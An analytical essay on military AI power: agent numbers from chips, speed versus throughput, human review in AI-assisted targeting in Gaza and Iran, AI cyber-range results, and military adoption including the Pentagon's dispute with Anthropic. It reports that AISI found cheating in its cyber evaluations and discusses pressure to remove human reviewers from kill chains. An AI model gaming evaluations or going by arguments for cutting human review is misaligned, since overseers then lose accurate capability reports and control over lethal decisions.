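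However, a large military or intelligence service has millions of jobs that hardly depend on one another. In *AI 2027*, American officials value Agent-2 mainly because thousands of copies can search for weaknesses in computer networks at once, although each is slightly worse than the best human hackers. A state with a seventh as many agents takes seven times as long to complete such a search.

AI research is a harder case because researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Dean expects OpenBrain to spend 35 per cent of its computing power on experiments by the end of 2027. He keeps the share for running research agents at 6 per cent because extra agents would take chips from the experiments. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes a dispute over how much the need for experiments limits progress. Defenders of the scenario argue that better researchers get more out of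 the same chips, and sceptics answer that learning how to do so also takes experiments.

If the sceptics are right, a state with more chips gains less from running extra research agents. It could still use those chips to run more experiments, so computing power would remain an advantage in AI research even after extra agents stopped helping.

### Cheaper models and longer reasoning

A state with few chips could try to compensate with a more efficient model. In the worked example, cutting the active parameters from 100 billion to 14 billion without losing ability would let China run about 143 million agents on its 2 million H100-equivalents, almost as many as the United States could run with the larger model. Dean expects large savings of this kind. In his forecast, OpenBrain's best model shrinks from ten trillion parameters to two trillion during 2027 while becoming far more capable.

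But a more efficient model changes the ratio of agents between two states only while just one of them has it. If the United States got the same smaller model, it could run about a billion agents. At present, it could download most of China's best models. A government could keep an efficient military model secret, but rivals might steal it or work out the method.

Models that need less computing power can still help the weaker state, even if every state has them. A state that needs a million agents to watch its own networks may be unable to run that many today, but could run more than enough if each agent needed a fifth of the computing power. Once it has enough agents for its most important jobs, its rival's larger total matters less.

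Longer reasoning reduces the number of tasks a state can work on at once, as Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation GovAI. Developers can often get better answers from the same model by letting it produce many more tokens before it answers, but this takes more computing. If each task takes 100 times as much computing, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many.

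When jobs require many more tokens, the number of agents stays the same but each takes much longer to finish. Ten million agents producing 50 tokens a second each make 500 million tokens a second in total. Together they complete 1.8 million jobs an hour if each job takes a million tokens, but only 18,000 if each takes 100 million.

Longer reasoning cuts both states' output by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ratio either. But it makes chips scarce again, and the state with more chips can let its agents reason for longer. Two states with identical weights could then differ in the quality of their agents' work as well as the number of jobs they finish. Ord concludes that stealing weights would become less valuable, since the thief would still pay most of the cost of using them.

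As an exception, Ord says that a state or group that wants excellent answers to only a few problems, such as how to make a biological weapon, could concentrate its chips on those. He also cites evidence that the benefits of longer reasoning often level off after a few hundredfold or thousandfold increases, and he expects the largest gains in tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming.

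### Chips that governments do not control

National totals include many chips that companies use for shopping, advertising and entertainment. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 per cent of the computing power of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. OpenAI and the four other American developers with the most computing power together probably used less than half. Google rents out about half of its AI computing power or sells services that run on it, and in mid-2025 Meta used roughly half of its own to choose what people see on Facebook and Instagram.

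A government could run more agents than a rival whose country has more chips, if it controlled a large enough share of its own country's chips. Suppose the US government can direct 1 per cent of America's 14.4 million H100-equivalents and the Chinese government can direct 10 per cent of China's 2 million. At the worked example's rate of about ten agents per H100-equivalent, the US government would have 1.4 million agents and the Chinese government 2 million. China's government would have more agents whenever its share of its country's chips was more than about seven times the US government's share. *AI 2027* assumes that China would centralise its chips, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues say that the Chinese government can direct capital with a unity of purpose that democracies rarely match.

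American computing power is also becoming more concentrated, though in companies rather than the state. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they started with 20 per cent and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80 per cent within five years. A government could then reach most of the world's AI chips by dealing with only two companies.

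Chips can change users quickly when someone pays enough. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, from its competitor xAI. The deal also covers part of Colossus 2 and is worth up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone could run three million agents in the worked example. A government could make similar deals and spread its agents over many data centres because, as Ord notes, running a model doesn't require a single huge site as training does. In a war it might requisition chips, as governments requisitioned merchant ships in both world wars. The companies would lose the income that pays for new chips, so requisitioning would be much easier to sustain for a few weeks than for several years.

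## Operating speed: what it is and when it gives an advantage

A state that controls enough chips still has to choose between using them to run many slow agents or fewer fast ones. A military force also has to turn the agents' work into action, using people and weapons that operate at their own speeds.

Suppose two forces need the same analysis of an enemy's air defences. The analysis takes a million tokens, and each part builds on the one before, so only one agent can work on it. Force A has more agents, and its commander decides within an hour of the analysis being ready. Force B has faster agents, but its commanders don't meet until twelve hours after the analysis is ready.

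| | Force A | Force B |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Tokens per second per agent (serial speed) | 50 | 125 |
| Tokens per second in total (throughput) | 50 million | 12.5 million |
| Time for the analysis | 5.6 hours | 2.2 hours |
| Wait for a decision | 1 hour | 12 hours |
| Time until the force acts | 6.6 hours | 14.2 hours |

B's agents have two and a half times the serial speed of A's, but B has a quarter of A's throughput and takes more than twice as long to act. An automatic gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship has a much shorter decision cycle than either force. It reacts within seconds, although its computer does very little computation and couldn't plan anything.

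### Many slow agents or fewer fast ones

In batching, a chip reads the model's weights from memory once for many agents. A larger batch raises throughput because more agents share each reading, but it slows every agent down because the chip has more work to do before any of them gets its next token.

If reading the weights takes w milliseconds and each agent adds c milliseconds, each agent in a batch of b gets one token every w + cb milliseconds. The example below uses invented values of 10 for w and 0.1 for c.

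| Agents in the batch | Time per token | Tokens per second per agent | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 ms | 99 | 99 |
| 10 | 11 ms | 91 | 909 |
| 100 | 20 ms | 50 | 5,000 |
| 400 | 50 ms | 20 | 8,000 |

Raising each agent's speed from 50 tokens a second to 91 cuts this chip's total output by 82 per cent. Fast agents can therefore be much more expensive than under the earlier formula for the number of agents, in which doubling their speed only halves their number. Smaller batches can't raise each agent's speed on this chip above 99 tokens a second. To go faster, an operator can split the weights across several chips that read their parts at the same time, but those chips need very fast links to one another.

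Customers can already choose to run some models faster. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 produces 52.8 tokens a second at its ordinary speed, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Its fast mode is roughly 2.5 times as fast, or about 130 tokens a second, at twice the price per token. The model is the same in both modes, according to Anthropic's *Fast mode*. OpenAI offers a similar speed-up for GPT-5.6 Sol and promises more than 80 tokens a second almost all the time.

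An agent in Anthropic's fast mode produces 2.5 times as many tokens an hour at twice the price per token, so it costs five times as much per hour to run. A fixed budget therefore buys a fifth as many fast agents as ordinary ones. In February 2026, fast mode for an older model, Opus 4.6, cost up to six times the ordinary price per token, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. At six times the price, the same budget would have bought a fifteenth as many. Prices depend on competition and on the cost of running chips, so they are only a rough guide to how many agents a government with its own chips would give up for speed.

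Anthropic recommends fast mode when work is urgent or a person is waiting for it, and ordinary speed for long tasks that agents do by themselves. By that standard, a general who needs a plan by morning should pay for speed, while an intelligence service with a million old documents to search should run more agents.

### Serial speed in research and planning

The case for serial speed is strongest in research and planning. A researcher has to see why one idea failed before choosing the next, and a planner has to work out the enemy's reply to the first move before choosing the second. Extra agents can explore more alternatives at each step, but each step still has to wait for the one before it. If agents could do research as well as people and 30 times as fast, they would do 30 years of thinking in one year. They could also spend some of that time writing software that made them even faster.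 A state with slower agents couldn't then catch up just by running more of them.

Extra thinking time brings diminishing returns, but it can still give a large advantage. Chess programs play better when they have longer to think, but each doubling of the time adds at most a roughly constant amount to their strength, so having 1,000 times as long adds only about ten of these increments. Human research has diminishing returns too, yet an air force from 1961 would have had little chance against one from 1991, which had the benefit of 30 more years of research.

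The more serious objection is that faster thinking does not make experiments, factories or weapons run faster. Suppose a new drone takes 18 months to develop, with six months for design on a computer and twelve for flight tests and building a production line. Agents that think 30 times as fast cut the design work to about six days, but the drone still takes just over a year, so the project goes only about 1.5 times as fast. If a piece of attack software takes six months to design and two weeks to test, the same agents deliver it in about 20 days, almost ten times as fast.

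Better simulations could replace some flight tests, but engineers would still have to check the simulations against real flights. Serial speed therefore helps most where nearly all the work happens on computers. AI research is partly like this, although its experiments take chips and time.

### Amdahl's law and the human reviewer

Amdahl's law limits the gain from faster agents just as it limits the gain from extra ones, because the steps that don't speed up soon take most of the time. For example, a targeting cycle might last 60 minutes from the first sighting to the order to fire. If software does 50 minutes of that work, such as comparing images and choosing a weapon, 100 times faster, those steps take 30 seconds, but a person still spends ten minutes reviewing the result.

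| Targeting cycle | Length | Times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 60 minutes | 1 |
| Software does 50 minutes of the work 100 times faster | 10.5 minutes | 5.7 |
| Software does the same work 1,000 times faster | 10.05 minutes | 6.0 |
| Software 100 times faster, review cut to two minutes | 2.5 minutes | 24 |
| Software also does the review, 100 times faster | 0.6 minutes | 100 |

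Automation raises the human review's share of the cycle from 17 per cent to 95 per cent. A commander who already has the software saves less than half a minute by making it ten times faster, but almost ten minutes by removing the reviewer. The pressure to remove the reviewer therefore grows as the rest of the system gets faster.

A commander who only wants to strike more targets could add reviewers instead. Reviewing a thousand targets a day at ten minutes each takes 167 hours, which seven reviewers on duty at all times can provide. Review would still delay each strike by ten minutes, which matters if the target is a missile launcher about to drive away or if an enemy missile will arrive within that time.

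The weapon's travel time also reduces the gain. A cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour needs 67 minutes to reach a target 1,000 kilometres away. Removing the reviewer then cuts the time between sighting and impact from about 77 minutes to 67, or by 13 per cent. Saving ten minutes usually gives no advantage against a building, which can't move.

### Boyd's loop

Much military writing about speed goes back to John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who became a theorist. He described combat as a loop in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts, then observes the result. Orienting means using training and experience to make sense of what one sees. In the Korean War, American F-86 pilots did well against the MiG-15, although it could climb faster. Boyd thought this was partly because the F-86's better view and quicker controls let its pilots switch manoeuvres sooner.

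If one side completes its decision loop faster, it changes the situation before the other has responded to the last change. The slower side keeps reacting to conditions that no longer exist, and may eventually stop functioning as a force. On this theory, a side whose AI shortens the loop could beat a larger enemy without destroying most of it.

Critics doubt that speed helps armies as much as it helps pilots. Even in Korea, many American pilots were better trained than their opponents, so speed may not explain their success. An army also contains thousands of people with overlapping decision loops, and a division can't change direction every ten minutes even if its headquarters can change plans that quickly. Waiting is sometimes better, for example when the enemy is running out of missiles.

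Boyd gave most weight to orientation, which simplified versions of his theory often neglect. A side that misunderstands the situation gains nothing from acting on its mistake sooner. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, similarly warns that armed forces may sacrifice human consideration to gain speed as AI tools become routine.

### AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

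The US military finds and selects many of its targets with the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. Maven puts satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals on a single map, labels possible targets and suggests weapons for them. In the 2026 war with Iran, Maven also used Anthropic's Claude to rank targets by importance and draft legal justifications, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026).

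*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the American think tank CSIS, quotes Maven's founding director, Drew Cukor, who recalled that people used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. If software made the collecting instantaneous, Amdahl's law implies that the same people could do 33 times as much work. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the output of a cell from the 2003 Iraq War that had drawn on more than 2,000. Output per person rose a hundredfold, but the decision cycle didn't necessarily get shorter.

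Most figures for actual campaigns come from the governments that fought them. *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026), by the civilian harm monitor Airwars, compares those governments' announcements. The last row of the table below uses the total that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, gave in a speech covered by Breaking Defense.

| Campaign | Targets announced | Average per day |
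|---|---|---|
| US-led coalition against Islamic State, first six months | just over 3,000 | about 16 |
| Israel in Gaza, October 2023 | 11,000 in 23 days | 478 |
| Israel in Lebanon, autumn 2024 | 12,500 in about two months | about 200 |
| United States in Yemen, 2025 | over 1,000 in 52 days | just under 20 |
| Israel in Iran, June 2025 | 900 in 12 days | 75 |
| United States in Iran, 2026 | 13,000 in 38 days | 342 |

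The clearest change is in Gaza. Airwars cites the Israeli magazine *+972*, which found that Israel's air force used to run out of worthwhile targets when it struck 100 to 200 a day. An AI system called Habsora, or "the Gospel", then let the military identify new targets much faster, and the rate rose to between two and five times the old one. The magazine also reported that operators reviewed the targets Habsora selected only very briefly before a strike.

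US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, which CSIS says is ten times what was possible before Maven. An anonymous official quoted in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* claims that language models make targeting another five times faster. Both claims are hard to check. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war.

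The first day also has a simpler explanation. According to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, US forces were working through a target list that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had kept for a long time. The pace then eased, probably because commanders were saving missiles that cost about $3.5 million each. It picked up again between the seventh and tenth days, once damage to Iran's air defences allowed American planes to use cheaper and more plentiful munitions. By the end of the third week it had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. The supply of missiles and the state of Iran's defences seem to have mattered more than the speed of analysis.

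The smaller campaigns support this. Central Command was already using Maven in 2024, yet it struck fewer than 20 targets a day in Yemen a year later. Israel had Habsora when it struck 75 targets a day in Iran in June 2025. Both governments could probably have found more targets, but they had narrower aims or fewer aircraft within reach.

Computing power doesn't seem to have been the limit either. Breaking Defense reports that US defence department users used 20 billion tokens a day during the war. About 4,600 agents working non-stop at 50 tokens a second could produce that many. Even if each chip ran only ten agents, 460 chips would be enough. An opinion article in Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, relays a claim that Maven can now process 5,000 targets a day. If that is true, American forces struck only about 7 per cent as many targets as Maven can process.

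The worst known error came on the first day of the war, when American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Military Times reported at least 168 deaths, citing UN and Iranian officials, while a later UN mission counted 157. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base, on land that had once belonged to the base. A wall had separated the two since at least 2016, but the American targeting database still listed the site as military.

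An American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which draws on a Bloomberg report about an internal Pentagon inquiry. Officials cited in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* said that the order for an overwhelming first assault had shortened the time for finalising targets, and that some staff had relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not published the inquiry by 23 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), so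 AI's part in the error remains uncertain.

Speed did little to justify the risk in this case, because the school was a fixed building and staff could have checked the list of fixed targets weeks before the war. Faster targeting also means that errors in the data lead to more mistaken strikes each day. If one record in a hundred is wrong and nobody notices, a force that strikes 20 targets a day will hit a wrong one every five days on average, and a force that strikes 1,000 a day will hit ten wrong ones daily.

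It is much less clear whether faster targeting changed the outcome of these wars. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* cites *Washington Post* sources who said Maven and Claude had reduced Iran's ability to strike back. That is plausible, since destroying launchers limits how much Iran can fire. But Iran still launched thousands of missiles and drones, and American control of much of its airspace could also explain the loss of launchers. In Gaza, the war went on for almost two years after Israel struck its first 11,000 targets.

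Lebanon is better evidence that speed gives an advantage. Israel struck 1,600 targets there on the first day, and Hezbollah agreed to a ceasefire about two months later. But Israel had also killed Hezbollah's leader and sent in ground troops. In all of these wars, the side with the faster targeting also had far greater air power, so they don't show what speed would achieve against an equal opponent.

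### Cyber attacks

Machine speed should matter more in attacks on computer networks, which involve no missile flights or factories. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers, and a full attack takes 32 steps, from finding a first weakness to taking over the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

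AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range "The Last Ones", in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version finished it in six of ten. That version also finished "Cooling Tower", a range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in three of ten.

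If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten agents succeeds is 97 per cent. On a real network, though, the first failed attempt might alert the defenders to the others. AISI's ranges have no active defenders, and a model is not penalised for setting off an alarm. AISI also announced in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so some results may overstate what the models can do.

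Other tests give some idea of speed, which these success rates don't measure. According to Digital Today, GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to work out how an unfamiliar program functioned, a task that might take an expert 12 hours, or about 70 times as long. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave Claude agents a set of hacking challenges from an earlier RAND study. People in that study had almost never solved the harder ones, even with chatbots and eight hours. The agents solved every challenge, each in less than an hour, for under $20 in total.

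If an agent could keep up the 70-fold pace throughout an attack that takes a human 20 hours, it would finish in 17 minutes, though one task is weak evidence for this extrapolation. A team that needed an hour to notice an intruder and respond would have 19 hours to spare against a human attacker, but would be 43 minutes too late against the agent.

Human approval could remove most of the attacker's advantage. If an officer spent ten minutes approving each of the 32 steps, the attack would take more than five and a half hours. With a single approval at the start, it would take 27 minutes, but the officer would have to approve the attack before anyone knew what the agent would find or do in the network.

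## From model to fielded system: how fast states adopt AI

Besides setting rules about who approves an attack, armies adopting AI have to clean up their data, connect new software to old networks, train people and rethink their tactics. If one army takes two years to do this and another takes five, the second may go to war with older AI even if its country makes better models. This applies to agents in a data centre as well as to drones in the field.

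### Cost and organisational change

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation must change to use it. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. An innovation costs armies less if civilian buyers help pay for its development. A force changes more easily if it experiments a lot, has had little time to form habits, and doesn't define its purpose by a particular weapon.

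The aircraft carrier was expensive and hard to learn to use, and most navies never had a useful carrier force. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, HMS *Argus*, in 1918. But the Royal Navy used aircraft mainly to support its battleships, and for most of the 1920s and 1930s it had to share control of them with the air force. The American and Japanese navies started later and learned to use carriers as a fleet's main striking force. In the 1920s, officers on the first American carrier, USS *Langley*, roughly tripled the number of planes it could operate by parking them on the deck and changing how crews landed and moved them. By 1942 American and Japanese carriers were fighting battles in which the opposing ships never came within sight of one another.

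Horowitz expects rich, established powers to adopt innovations that are expensive but demand little organisational change, and so to stay ahead. Newer organisations may benefit more from innovations that are cheap but demand a lot of change. Almost any army can use a commercial model to summarise reports, but a drone swarm could require a new command structure, as Paul Scharre said in an October 2025 podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez. Armies divide soldiers into squads, platoons and companies because no commander can personally direct 10,000 people, whereas 10,000 networked drones might coordinate without those layers. On Horowitz's theory, armies should differ much more in how well they use swarms than in how well they use AI to summarise reports.

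### Electricity as a precedent

Jeffrey Ding applies a similar idea to whole economies. His diffusion theory, set out in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), is that a country gains more from spreading a general-purpose technology through many industries than from inventing it. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in much of science, but the United States trained large numbers of ordinary engineers and spread machine tools through its factories. In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, Bego (2026) likewise separates the race to build the best AI from the races to spread it through the economy and to find uses for it. Bego thinks China and smaller countries are better placed in the last two.

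In *Engines of Power* (2023), Ding and Allan Dafoe extended the theory to armed forces, using electricity as their case. They expect a general-purpose technology to affect armed forces broadly but after a long delay, and to favour states with a strong civilian industry in it. Practical generators appeared in the late 1860s. According to the economic historian Paul David, electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900, and took about two more decades to reach half. Owners had to redesign their factories to get the full benefit. Navies began using radio around 1900, and radar followed in the 1930s. Electricity also helped armed forces indirectly, by making aluminium cheap enough for building aircraft in large numbers.

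AI may spread faster than electricity did because armies already have computers and networks to run it on. Scharre expects the fastest adoption in cyberwarfare, which, unlike physical warfare, doesn't depend on transport and supplies. He thinks the shift to swarms will probably take several decades.

### Whether slow adoption cancels a lead

Slow military adoption does not by itself erase a lead in AI models. If country A gets a new model six months before country B, and both armies need three years to put it to use, A will still be using it six months before B. An article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, calls America's lead of a few months effectively meaningless for military purposes because armed forces take years to absorb the technology, but that delay alone doesn't support the conclusion.

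If A's model leads by m months, A's army takes a months to adopt it and B's army takes b months, then

A's lead in fielded systems = m + b − a

In this example, state A has a six-month lead in models and takes 36 months to adopt them. If state B takes 30 months, the two armies finish together. If B takes only 24, it finishes six months ahead. The Cipher Brief's conclusion may still be right, because a proportionally small difference between long projects can exceed six months. If B takes 20 per cent less time than A, it saves more than seven months.

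Armies also have to replace each model with a newer one. If an army installs a new model every T months and takes d months to prepare it, the model in use is on average d + T/2 months behind the best one available to that army. Suppose American soldiers get a new model once a year after three months of preparation, and Chinese soldiers get one every month after one month of preparation. On average, the American soldiers' model is nine months behind America's best, and the Chinese soldiers' model is a month and a half behind China's best. If China's best model trails America's by six and a half months, the Chinese soldiers' model is eight months behind America's best, one month less than the American soldiers' model.

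### The American strategy of January 2026

Pete Hegseth's January memorandum sets a much faster schedule than the one in this example. It tells the Pentagon to have the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. It also starts seven projects:

| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with AI |
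| Agent Network | AI agents help to manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes |
| Ender's Foundry | Faster and better simulations |
| Open Arsenal | Turning technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Deterrence that relies less on fixed deployments |
| GenAI.mil | Leading commercial models for three million staff |
| Enterprise Agents | AI agents for office work |

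Under the Department of War memorandum, each project has a single leader, reports every month and had to give a first demonstration within six months. An official who refuses the AI office's request for data must justify the refusal within seven days. A new board can waive internal rules that slow projects down. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review. The memorandum also states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

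The board can't waive laws, though. Courtney notes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that the defence act for 2026 sets binding requirements alongside the 30-day rule. The budget didn't match the ambition either, according to The Cipher Brief.

The evidence on GenAI.mil, the platform for everyday use, is mixed. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official as saying that work that takes four hours on government systems takes 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription. The official couldn't build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to an email inbox. But the platform's staff were training sailors in Hawaii to build agents in July, so access may differ between units. Another official refuses to look at any work that staff haven't run through AI at least once.

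New models have also arrived late. Hegseth announced in early 2026 that the military would use xAI's Grok on its classified and unclassified networks. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano see this plan as part of a push to make up for years of using too little AI. According to Vincent, the new models on GenAI.mil had only recently come online by September.

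Many soldiers in the field can't use these tools. The Cipher Brief reports that the Pentagon can reach OpenAI's models only through the cloud, so it can't build them into weapons or sensors. An enemy would try to cut the connection to the cloud early in a war. In March 2026 the US Army announced Project ARIA, an effort to develop AI that works when communications fail, but the project is still at an early stage.

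The Replicator programme was meant to deliver thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months of August 2023, but it yielded only hundreds. Its successor, Drone Dominance, buys simpler drones in stages. The plan published in December 2025 called for 30,000 drones from 12 companies in the first stage, at about $5,000 each. By the last stage, five companies would supply 150,000 at about $2,300 each. Companies whose drones do badly in soldiers' tests lose later orders. To adopt the drones they receive, units also need trained operators, spare parts and tactics that make use of them.

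### The Chinese military

China's armed forces have their own programme of "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI would assist or automate much of what they do. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found 343 AI contracts in Chinese military purchasing records from 2020. It estimated that China's military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, the same order of magnitude as American spending at the time.

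China's government has more power over its technology companies than the US government has over its own. The Cipher Brief claims that China could put these companies to work for its military "tomorrow", while the United States would first have to pass a law. But a company can supply a model long before officers know how to use it. One known military use of DeepSeek's models is in hospitals.

Chinese military writers often describe their own side as unready. Since about 2015 the military press has criticised the "five incapables", commanders who can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles and found experts worried about data, networks, sensors and the difficulty of testing AI. Some may exaggerate to win funding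 or show support for reform. But Aaron Estes, a former American defence official, told The Cipher Brief about similar problems at the Pentagon, including messy data and old systems not designed for AI.

Scharre thinks armed forces learn what works mainly by fighting. The United States has used AI tools in several recent campaigns, whereas China hasn't fought a major war since 1979. Chinese officers can study the fighting in Ukraine and Iran, but they have had much less chance to learn which of their own systems fail in combat.

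### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A state can also have an advanced model and decide not to use it. The US military began using Claude in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic was the first company to put a leading model on the government's classified networks, and in July 2025 it won a $200 million Pentagon contract.

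Anthropic and the Pentagon then fell out over limits on how the military could use Claude. Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, which relays a *New York Times* report, says that Anthropic started with 25 pages of restrictions but eventually asked only for assurances that the military wouldn't use its products for domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use". In his January memorandum, Hegseth had already ordered officials to put similar wording into every AI contract within 180 days.

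On 3 March 2026 Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered Anthropic's products removed from Pentagon systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

This replacement helps show how fast the Pentagon can change models. Vincent reports that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other companies' models by 10 September, shortly after the deadline. Changing suppliers is harder than installing a new version of the same model, and Maven had switched months earlier. Even so, the whole process took more than six times as long as the 30 days in Hegseth's strategy. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that relying on a single model had been a mistake.

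In mid-July the US Air Force told several of the largest contractors to remove Anthropic's products from software for weapons and control systems by 1 September. About a month later, the contractors learned that they didn't have to do so immediately, although the outcome of the lawsuits could change this again.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals intelligence agency, continued to test Anthropic's Mythos. It used the model to test American military networks and look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. NSA officials argued that flaws in American military systems would be much harder to find and fix without the model. A former senior official compared giving up Mythos to "unilateral disarmament".

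The loss may have been small for ordinary analysis, because other companies had good models too. Michael told reporters that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster, though he was not neutral. The loss was harder to make up for in cyber operations. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had done well in some of the same tests as Mythos, but the NSA evidently didn't want to depend on a replacement.

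The Pentagon's remaining suppliers also set limits. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The dispute is therefore about who interprets the limits and whether the company can build them into the model, as well as which uses the company excludes.

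Two courts have reached different results under different laws. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside one of the designations, and its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record of its reasons "slim". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why". Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and the Pentagon could reasonably fear that these would block tasks it considered necessary.

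The ban was still in force in late November. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Michael said on 20 November that the Pentagon wasn't using Claude for "war activities", according to a reposted account of his CNBC interview (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*).

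The rest of the government can still buy from Anthropic. *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (unwire.hk, 2026) reports that on 1 December the company opened a newer version, Mythos 5.2, to approved cybersecurity teams in the American public sector. The US military can use the model only in exceptional cases.

### A competition in adoption

Scharre calls the contest between the United States and China an "adoption competition" and says AI takes up only about 1 per cent of the US defence budget. In his view, the military that finds the best way to use a technology usually gains more than the one that gets it first or has the best version, and the history of the aircraft carrier supports this view.

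AI's small share of the Pentagon's budget is weaker evidence of how much AI American forces use, because it leaves out private spending on models and because software can matter a great deal without costing much. The Pentagon's request of more than $13 billion for autonomous systems would be about 1.3 per cent of a trillion-dollar budget, but it is roughly what the newest American aircraft carrier cost to build.

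A more serious objection is that capable agents could do much of the adoption work. Suppose a project takes 36 months, with 18 for software and data, six for security approval and 12 for training. Agents that do the software and data work ten times faster would cut the total to just under 20 months. A rival that needed 20 per cent less time would then save only about four months, which would not make up for a six-month lead in models. If so, better AI would make organisational slowness less of a handicap, and having the best model first would matter more than Horowitz's theory suggests.

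Some early evidence supports this. Unwire.hk reports that one analyst at the contractor Booz Allen used Mythos Preview to review eight working systems, with 138 collections of code, in 12 days. Booz Allen says such a review used to take a larger team several months. Some organisations in the same trial programme reported at least 129,000 confirmed software flaws in four months, but Anthropic hasn't said how many were serious or have been fixed. The company expects checking the results to become the bottleneck and advises managers to assign more people to it.

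Agents also need permission to do the work. The official who was 12 times as productive at home already had a capable model, but the government system didn't allow building agents or connecting the model to email. An army that won't give agents access to its networks can't use them to speed up the rest of adoption.

Removing such barriers too quickly creates the opposite problem. In 2003 American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq, killing three airmen, although the Patriot had been in service for years. Scharre worries that people tend to trust automation too much, citing fatal crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot. Staff who relied on Maven before the Minab strike may also have trusted it too much.

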